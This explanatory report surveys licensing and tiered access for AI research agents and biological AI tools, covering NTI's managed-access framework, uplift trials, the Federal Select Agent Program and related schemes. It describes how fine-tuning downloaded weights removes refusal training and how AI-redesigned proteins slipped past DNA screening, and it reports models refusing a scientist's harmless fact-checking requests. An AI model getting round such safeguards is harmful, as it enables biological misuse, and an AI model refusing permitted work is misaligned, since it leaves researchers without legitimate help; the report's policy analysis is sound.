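# Licensing and Tiered Access for Autonomous AI Scientist Systems

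## What tiered access is and why it is proposed for AI research systems

Tiered access is a system in which users must pass stricter checks to use more dangerous capabilities. In AI for scientific research, anyone may use the ordinary models, but the most capable ones are available only to people whose identity, employer and purpose have been verified. A gated model is a model, or a version of one, that only approved users may use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has published a framework of this kind for biology, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that apply parts of the idea. The checks exist because much of biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, knowledge that helps a laboratory make a vaccine overlaps with knowledge that could help someone make a disease worse.

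### Research agents and the tools they drive

A research agent, or AI scientist, is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, running software and interpreting results. Most are built on a large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. One example is CRISPR-GPT, a group of cooperating agents for gene editing. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that it plans experiments and writes the protocols, and that junior researchers have successfully edited genes with its help.

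A biological AI tool is a narrower kind of model, trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins, genomes or molecules. For example, RFdiffusion generates new protein structures that meet a stated requirement, such as binding to a chosen target. It doesn't read papers or explain its designs, and a person with no background in protein design would struggle to choose its inputs or interpret its outputs.

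An AI agent can operate specialised protein design software. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi (2026) connected a language model to Rosetta, a program that designs proteins from the physics of their atoms. The agent runs the program, looks at the result and revises its design. On ordinary proteins, it matched both specialised models and human experts. Instructions alone often failed to produce valid commands, so much of the work went into the software connecting the model to Rosetta. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) also divided the work between a general model and a specialised one. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled a research dossier on each target protein and wrote 200 specifications for it, and a separate design model produced one structure per specification.

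A rule that covers only the agent or only the tool can therefore miss what the two can do together. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested models with tools on a dual-use protein design job, whose details they withheld. Seven of the 15 leading models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. The best of the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, picked suitable tools in all ten runs but averaged 0.3 or less out of 1 at devising a design strategy. Cai and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps to estimate success on the whole job, and get about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is low, but these models are already at least a generation old.

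### What an API gives a user, and what weights give

A developer can offer a model through an API, an interface that lets users' software send requests to the model while it stays on the host's computers. The developer can also give users the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

When a request goes through an API, the host knows which account sent it. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, can check the request or the answer and block anything in a restricted category. Some hosts send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. The host can also keep records, notice a suspicious pattern over weeks and close the account. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without these controls. The model will still have been trained to refuse some requests,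 but whoever holds the weights can remove that training's effect by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data.

Recent testing shows the effect of these layers. Before OpenAI released one of its models in November 2026, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested several versions with different safeguards switched on. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests on one sensitive biology test, while versions with the full production safeguards refused them all. SecureBio reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, it could not have recalled them.

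Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this approach structured access and developed a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model through a service the developer controls, without receiving the model itself. Shevlane observes that software is both information that people can read and copy and a tool that they can use. Developers worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to withhold. He thinks that question has no good answer for dual-use technology, because withholding enough information to prevent misuse also prevents legitimate use. For example, Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online,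 and then they could use it without restriction.

Lending the tool avoids the dilemma if two kinds of control work together. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the model or into the procedure around it, such as a developer's vetting of applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own copy, since either would let them escape the use controls. Shevlane accepts that a developer could build some of these controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, but he considers them much stronger in a hosted system.

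One objection to tiered access is that it gives power to the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that the company hosting a model need not decide who gets access, because it could delegate that decision to another body, or a government could regulate it. This answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open who the other body would be and why a company would defer to it.

### Precedents in genetics, and three meanings of "licence"

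Biology already had similar arrangements. Since 2007 the US National Institutes of Health has run dbGaP, a database of genetic and health data from research volunteers. Anyone can read the descriptions of its studies, but to see data on individual volunteers, a researcher must apply to a committee, state a purpose and get an institution to co-sign. Shevlane compares API access to a closer parallel, companies that make DNA to order. The customer receives the DNA without using the machine that makes it, and the company screens the order for dangerous sequences first. As these machines become more common, some researchers have called for manufacturers to build locks into them. Those manufacturers would be in roughly the same position as a developer who has to protect a model on someone else's computer.

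"Licensing" can mean several things, and arguments about it often go wrong because people use the word differently. A licence may be a permit from a state, like a driving licence. A government could require one of developers, users or both, and acting without it would be illegal. A licence may also be a contract with the developer, here called a usage agreement, which sets what a user may do with a model, its outputs or its weights. A developer can attach such a contract to weights that people download, but it then has to discover a breach before it can respond. Finally, "licensed" users may be users whose accounts were activated after somebody checked them. Banks call the underlying duty know your customer (KYC), which means verifying who a customer is before serving them and watching for suspicious activity afterwards.

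Approval is the quickest of these to withdraw, since the host only has to close an account, but it gives the host no control over a copy that has already left its systems. A permit carries the heaviest penalties and probably takes the longest to set up. One researcher could need all of them for the same model. Most working schemes combine approval with a contract, which doesn't require government involvement.

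### How much the models help

The main worry behind the proposals is that AI will let an individual or a small group do harm that used to take a trained team. Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can get more from the same help. Insiders at legitimate institutions may already have passed any vetting. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

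Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person can do something with a tool than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory, run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who scored their samples did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

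This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the 77 superforecasters and specialists surveyed beforehand also predicted rates that were too high, at 27% and 12%. The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 that the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attempt would involve.

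Many readers took the result to mean that hands-on skill was the barrier, but the newest work on the trial casts doubt on that. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which 12 people in the AI group had succeeded. The original coding suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials, so nearly everyone seemed to have failed at the laboratory work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The reanalysis covers only one task, and nobody can know whether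 the people with the wrong materials would have failed anyway. But it suggests that part of the reassuring result was due to the limitations of mid-2025 models rather than novices' lack of hands-on skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

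Results differ for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were small, with ten people in one part of the study and 47 in the other, and the models again dated from mid-2025. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

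The largest of these studies found the least uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model and some using only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people started from scratch with AI and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria, and Amazon added safeguards there before wider release. These criteria are demanding, the study covers a single model, and nobody carried out the plans, so the grades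 are expert guesses about what would have worked.

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, since answering questions, writing a plan and keeping cells alive are different skills. The figures are also an imperfect guide for tiered access, because all three experiments tested novices using a chatbot, whereas the schemes mostly concern agents that run specialist tools, and the people applying for the top tier are mostly trained scientists. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now and for laboratory trials about every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The main argument for acting on the present evidence is that models change in less time than it takes to run a trial.

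### Substitution, copying and burden

Restricting access to a model may not reduce the danger, even if the danger is real. The substitution test is whether a determined user can get the same capability elsewhere. Many biological tools are already free to download, and if one of them works about as well as the restricted model, the restriction mainly inconveniences honest people. If the substitute is worse or takes more skill to run, the restriction still has some value.

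The copying test is whether someone can reproduce the restricted model. A thief could steal its weights, or a customer could train another model on its answers, a method called distillation that passes on some of the original's abilities. Coding agents may provide another route. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built an evaluation of whether they can recreate a closed biological tool from limited public information. AISI built it because, if agents can do this, withholding the original may no longer protect against its misuse (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

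The last test is the burden on legitimate researchers. They face paperwork and waiting, and some science is lost because researchers who never hold the weights can study or adapt the model only in ways the host permits. There are also false positives, where a safeguard blocks a harmless request or vetting rejects a legitimate user. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, had harmless requests blocked in 2026 when he asked AI agents to check the facts in his own review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried ended up refusing, and he went back to checking the paper by hand (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*).

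## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for managed access

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, voluntary guidance for developers who worry about who might use their tools. Carter and Butchello (2026) use "managed access" to mean letting only validated users reach a risky tool. They recommend that a developer rate how much harm the tool could do, choose between releasing the model and hosting it behind an API, and check users as strictly as the potential harm and the type of release require. They expect fewer tools to fall in the framework's upper levels than in its lower ones.

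### Rating the tool

A developer starts from a list of ways a malicious person might misuse eight kinds of tool, from tools for protein engineering to those that automate experiments. Carter and Butchello adapted the list from a risk index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. The more a tool could help with any of these misuses, the higher its level: very low (1), low (2), medium (3) or high (4). A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

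New experimental data can raise a tool's level. Data are scarce in this field, especially on pathogens, so a model trained or tested on results that nobody else has may do things that no public model can. A tool may also move up if it produces working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work. A model that makes predictions or designs across many kinds of organism may also warrant a higher level than a model of one virus.

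Carter and Butchello give no thresholds for these features and no rule for combining them, so two careful developers could rate the same model differently. A developer also has a reason to rate their own tool low, because a higher level means more work. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment by people who know how weapons are developed and where such efforts get stuck, but they accept that many developers can't get that help. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) contains a simpler test for deciding which models need a review before anyone builds them. A model needs one if the developer can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or plans to train it on sensitive data. The test doesn't settle how to release the finished model. A month after the framework appeared, Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biology programme, wrote that NTI would next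 define the risk tiers clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Checking the user

Carter and Butchello describe three sets of checks, and each stricter set includes the easier ones. The easiest set, an affiliation check, establishes that the user is identifiable and belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in these tools. Software can test the email address or phone number. The developer then looks for an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer looks for its website or another public source.

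A reason check applies to users who must also show why they want the tool. The developer confirms their identity more rigorously, by phone or video call or with a government identity document. It also looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an ORCID (a permanent identification number for researchers). For someone at a company, public information about the company's work can serve instead. Users should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

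A project check ties access to specific work. The user supplies evidence such as a grant document or proof that the institution supports or oversees the project. The developer can also contact a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

The framework takes these practices from companies that make DNA to order, but the companies are stricter. When a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin, the company often asks for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer, but the framework doesn't require one even at level 4. Carter and Butchello argue that the tools only produce designs on a computer, and somebody still has to make what was designed. This argument is weaker for a tool connected to laboratory robots, and they say such systems may need more oversight.

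These measures help developers spot impostors but do much less about insiders, whose credentials are real. *Know your scientist*, another 2026 proposal, would have institutions vouch for their own researchers, which at least moves the decision closer to people who know the applicant.

### Matching checks to risk and form of access

The table below shows which check applies to each combination.

| Risk level | User receives the full model | User reaches the model through an API |
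|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | None | None |
| 2 (low) | Affiliation check | None |
| 3 (medium) | Reason check | Affiliation check |
| 4 (high) | Project check | Reason check |

Hosting the model lowers the requirement by one level, unless it is already at level 1. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, already works roughly this way, since anyone can use a hosted version but only non-commercial users can download the weights.

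The lighter checks reflect the host's ability to monitor users and screen their requests after granting them access. Carter and Butchello add that a host could ask heavy users for more verification, but they concede that many methods of oversight are underdeveloped. A developer who lowers the checks today may therefore be relying on monitoring that hardly exists yet. Level 2 has a particular gap because API users go through no checks. The host could block a suspicious request, but it might not know whom to contact, and the same person could probably return under another name.

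A developer can release some parts of the full model (code, training data and weights) without the others. Code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge what is new. Code and training data let a competent person with enough computing power train an equivalent model, so withholding only the weights works as long as training is too expensive for most people. If the training data are private, the developer can restrict those instead. Other researchers have proposed access tiers for data.

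Once a user has the weights, the developer depends mostly on the licence to control them. Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence at level 1. At level 2, users may share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all. For the upper levels they suggest a signed agreement instead of a click on a web page, or a protected system in which users can work with the weights but cannot export them. The framework is weakest on the copying test for the models whose copies would do the most harm, because the protected system is only a suggestion. A developer could follow the framework and still send the weights of a level 4 model to every researcher with a documented project, and one leak would then put the model permanently out of the developer's control.

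### Two examples from start to finish

One of Carter and Butchello's examples is a general model trained on a large and diverse collection of protein or genome sequences. It works across many domains of life, which raises concern, but nobody has validated it experimentally, and they place it at level 2. Suppose a doctoral student wants the weights. She gives her university email address, the developer confirms that the university has a legitimate interest in such tools, and she can download the model. Her licence lets her share it with a colleague who would pass the same check. If the developer offers the model only through an API, anyone can use it without a check.

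If experiments later showed that the model's unusual designs work, the developer would have grounds to move it to level 3 and start checking the affiliation of API users. People who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies. Anyone who passed the affiliation check for downloads could also fine-tune a copy on pathogen data and end up with a more dangerous model than the one the developer rated. Level 2 therefore seems lenient for a model that is so easy to adapt.

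The other example is a much narrower model at a higher level. It is trained on genomes of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies commonly use to carry genes into patients' cells, and it designs variants that evade existing immunity. This is useful because a patient's immune system can otherwise block the treatment, but the same ability would be alarming in a model of a dangerous virus. Carter and Butchello think the model is unlikely to work for other viruses, which presumably keeps it out of level 4.

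At level 3, the student can use the API after an affiliation check. To download the model, she also has to show identification or take a call, demonstrate that she is part of the scientific community, complete any available training and explain why she needs the weights. The licence forbids her to share them, even with the colleague in her laboratory. If she is a first-year student with no publications, she can offer a "reasonable explanation" instead, but whether it is accepted depends on the reviewer.

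### How hosting can widen access

Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model can increase the number of people who use it. Publishing weights helps only people who have the computers to run the model and the expertise to set it up. A hosted service supplies the computing power and can have a simple interface, so a biologist who can't program could use the model from a laptop. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, a hub that offers bioinformatics tools online, as an example. Some APIs also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving its weights.

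This is a good argument for people who want predictions or designs from a model. It is weaker for peer review, reproducing results and improving the model, which often require the code, data and weights. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept these as legitimate reasons for full access whenever possible. They give no figures on how many people use hosted and downloadable versions of the same tool, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

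Hosting can also slow down researchers whose work is sensitive but legitimate. The biomedical research organisation Biohub runs a platform whose users must fill in a *Request for Research Access* form to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and approval may take up to 30 days.

### What the interviewees found difficult

Carter and Butchello began developing the framework by interviewing developers and funders about six cases in which an organisation had set up or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 people about an early version and circulated a full draft before an online workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed in all. The published list of contributors leans towards biosecurity organisations, funders and US national laboratories, with relatively few university scientists who build models, so their input may understate how unwelcome the checks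 would be in academic laboratories.

Cost was a problem mainly for small organisations, which had to pay for hosting and legal advice and expected to spend staff time on each new user. The national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and staff who vet collaborators. Carter and Butchello doubt that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could keep even a simple registration system going for years. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, has had the same difficulty outside biosecurity. Its notice *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned applicants in June 2026 to expect significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group behind the repository.

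Scientific publishing is another obstacle, because most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. In one of the six cases, a national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States and restricted it to federal agencies. The laboratory's staff run the model on request and brief the agency on the results. They have found few journals that will publish research based on it.

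Openness also helps academic careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees criticises Carter and Butchello for leaving this out. It took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most still would not treat a gated release as a meaningful contribution. A young researcher who follows the framework could therefore do extra work and get less credit for it. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This would help pay for hosting, but it would not help researchers get promoted.

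There are also no standard licence texts for biological AI tools. A small foundation that shares datasets told Carter and Butchello that one licence could not meet the needs of all its contributors, and that working out an approach took significant time and legal fees. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States (EBRC, 2026) recommends that White House science bodies write one data-use agreement for biological data. That could save organisations like this foundation a lot of work, though developers would still need terms for models.

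Fairness may be the hardest problem. A well-known employer and a long list of publications are easy to verify, so the checks favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. Interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge the evidence. But Carter and Butchello also want platforms to apply their criteria consistently, and dishonest applicants could exploit exceptions meant for honest people with unusual backgrounds. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) proposes starting from the people who reduce risk in practice, including diagnostic laboratories, agricultural health authorities and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks.

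Requiring people to identify themselves can deter them from seeking access. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to give their names because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign researchers might also find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government.

### The Microsoft and IBBIS data release

One tiered release was already operating before NTI published its framework. Microsoft researchers and their partners had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA companies missed them. They helped the companies strengthen the software and published the study in *Science* in October 2025. In a podcast, Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann recalled that a fix reached all the major screening systems within about two weeks. The team then spent a year and a half or more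 deciding what to publish and how.

The journal's reviewers had asked for sensitive details that the researchers wanted to withhold, so the researchers placed them with the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, which removes the funding problem that worried NTI's interviewees. The scheme also has rules for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue.

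The team sorted the restricted material into three tiers by how much it might help someone who wanted to do harm. The first tier contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening software caught them, and the third contains the code. For each item, the team asked how much publication would add to what was already public. As a result, they published much more in the final paper than in their December 2024 preprint, so the scheme seems to have increased openness in this case.

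The scheme does less well on the substitution test because the team used open-source design tools, so a skilled person could rebuild much of the process without asking IBBIS. Tessa Alexanian, the organisation's technical lead, claims only that the restricted material might make such a person's work easier. IBBIS also provides the material as a download instead of hosting it, so after approval it has to rely on the agreement.

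Alexanian says the vetting looks for reasons to exclude applicants ("what gets you out") rather than reasons to admit them. Most people who have a reason to want the data should be able to get it if they belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for not belonging to one. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can dispute them. This should reduce the bias against unusual applicants. Microsoft's accounts of the scheme don't give the number of people who have applied or been approved, so it is hard to know how much the vetting burdens legitimate researchers.

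### CEPI's planned platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access on a larger scale. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to be an AI platform whose agents carry out many steps of vaccine development, with data and tools for everything from tracking pathogens to preparing regulatory submissions. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter verification as they request riskier data or tools. The same system will protect clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary designs. CEPI needs legal agreements with its users to protect that information anyway, so it can add biosecurity terms without building a separate process.

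Sarah Carter co-wrote both CEPI's plan and NTI's framework, CEPI staff contributed to the framework, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio backs both projects, so the plan is not independent support for the framework. The platform will also be a harder case than those in the table, which applies to one tool at a time, because agents will be able to combine many tools, and tools that are low-risk individually may not be low-risk together. CEPI is working with the research organisation RAND to identify ways people might misuse the platform, and it is considering an AI agent to monitor the whole system.

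Slow vetting would be especially harmful here. Under its 100 Days Mission, CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, and a 30-day review like the longest ones at Biohub would take up almost a third of that time. CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria before an emergency, but participants at a workshop it held with the World Health Organization in Nairobi in March 2026 said that decisions about whom to trust should depend on local context. Criteria fixed in advance will be difficult to make sensitive to context. CEPI has not yet had to apply any, since Carter and Olsen describe technical development of the platform as "just beginning".

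## Vetting people through their institutions

Under NTI's framework, a tool's developer judges each applicant. Another approach gives most of this work to the applicant's employer, which already knows who they are and what they work on. The United States has controlled access to dangerous pathogens in roughly this way since 2003, so there is some evidence of what such a system catches and what burdens it imposes.

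### The Federal Select Agent Program

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Any organisation that wants to possess, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The organisation lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the planned work and the rooms. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the organisation must typically renew at least every three years.

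The rules grew out of a 1995 case described in *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), in which a man with ties to a white supremacist group obtained plague bacteria by convincing a supplier that his home was a laboratory. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he telephoned to complain about the delivery, and police recovered the vials unopened. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, it extended the controls to possession and required a check on every person with access.

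The institution and the FBI share that check, called a security risk assessment. The institution decides who has a legitimate need to work with the agents, and the FBI looks for legal reasons to refuse those people access. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and terrorism records. The law bars anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally and people dishonourably discharged from the military, among others. Reasonable suspicion of terrorist links can also block access. Approval lasts three years, and the FBI receives an alert if police arrest an approved person.

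Most of these criteria leave little room for favouritism, but several are only loosely related to bioterrorism. A scientist who used marijuana in the past year can fail the check even in a state where the drug is legal.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people, according to its annual report for 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country illegally, six had convictions and three used drugs. Nobody was refused for suspected terrorism. Four people appealed, and all four lost. The check may deter dangerous people from applying, or there may be hardly any such people, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

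Inspectors, who are allowed to arrive unannounced, made 196 visits in 2024 to examine laboratories, security plans and records. Officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations. They told the FBI about 14 security matters, nine of which concerned missing material. Eight of those nine were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the organisation later found the material. Nobody reported a theft. Morse cites a similar result for 2004 to 2010, when laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases but none of theft.

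This is encouraging, although nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. The programme also does poorly on the substitution test for some agents. Morse accepts the criticism that many of the agents occur naturally in the United States, where a person with some microbiology training could find them. The controls do more good for agents that no longer circulate, such as the smallpox virus.

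### What the rules cost research

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers per million dollars of US funding before and after the stricter rules of 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover, as a comparison. The table shows their figures as Morse reports them, with the resulting change in cost per paper.

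| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

By the usual summary, select agent research became two to five times as expensive, but *Klebsiella* research also became about 50% more expensive, which the rules can't explain. If the same background trend affected anthrax and Ebola research, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

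Even these lower figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities had also begun to make scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. Funding for research on these pathogens grew quickly after 2001, and a field may not be able to turn a surge of money into papers at the old rate. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original controls, so he isn't a neutral critic, but the objections are reasonable. The total number of papers also rose, so although the rules may have made the research less efficient, they did not stop the field from growing.

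Interviews give a better idea of where the time and money went. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, recalls waiting about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its highest-containment laboratory. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months to enter even the laboratory one level below, partly because the Army had added its own checks. Elizabeth Casman, who led the 2010 study, told Grant that paperwork had doubled the time some researchers' projects took. Others had diverted research money to cameras, guards and walls. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that when the government tightened the rules, it expected the first year to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400.

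Some of the burden of vetting does not appear in budgets. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, heard that many institutions had approved fewer staff and taken fewer visiting scientists to save on vetting. Some researchers had switched to unregulated topics, and some institutions had stopped select agent work entirely. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and could not estimate how common each problem was. The programme has shrunk from more than 400 facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012 to 230 organisations and 8,902 people at the end of 2024. But officials regularly revise the list of agents, and the three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the material, so the burden probably explains only part of the decline.

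New applicants can wait years. Of the 15 applications for registration that officials reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019. Existing members get faster answers. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88% of its final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days.

Still, most of the researchers affected support regulation. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% said the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the security risk assessment the most effective part of the rules.

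A scheme for AI models would avoid many of these expenses, because a hosted model requires no guards at the university and no inventory of samples. The waiting and paperwork would remain, and institutions would still be tempted to avoid the responsibility altogether. A popular model could also have many more users than the 8,902 people in the select agent system, so even cheap checks could be expensive in total.

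### The approved insider

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI eventually identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years at the same Army institute as Hensley. The case never came to trial, and the recent review *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* still describes the attack as a suspected insider crime.

The FBI's records check did not exist in 2001, so the attack doesn't show that the check failed. But if the FBI identified the right man, the check might not have stopped him. It catches people with convictions or other trouble on record, whereas a respected scientist with a clean record passes easily and has a real need for the material. Requiring an institution to vouch for its staff doesn't help either, because his institution would have vouched for him.

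Later changes to the rules relied less on records. After a 2010 presidential order, officials placed the 13 most dangerous agents in a special category. Institutions that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff every year to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and restrict who can enter the laboratories outside working hours. These measures depend on colleagues who see the person regularly. The host of an AI model can't observe its users in this way, but can keep a complete record of what they ask the model to do.

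### "Know Your Scientist"

In *Know your scientist* (February 2026), Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton propose combining what the institution knows about a person with what the host knows about that person's activity. Their proposal covers biological AI tools that users reach through an API.

Proponents of vetting would judge the user because they think judging the content doesn't work well enough. Existing software can't reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful. Screening tools can compare a design with known pathogens and toxins, but a sufficiently new design may resemble none of them. A host that relies on these tools has to choose between blocking a lot of legitimate research and letting dangerous designs through. It can avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether it has good reason to trust the user.

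A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity, their role and the legitimacy of the planned use. The host would keep a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. To get on the list, an institution might need a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a good compliance record. The host would demand more for riskier models. It would also refuse anyone on a government sanctions or terrorism list and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

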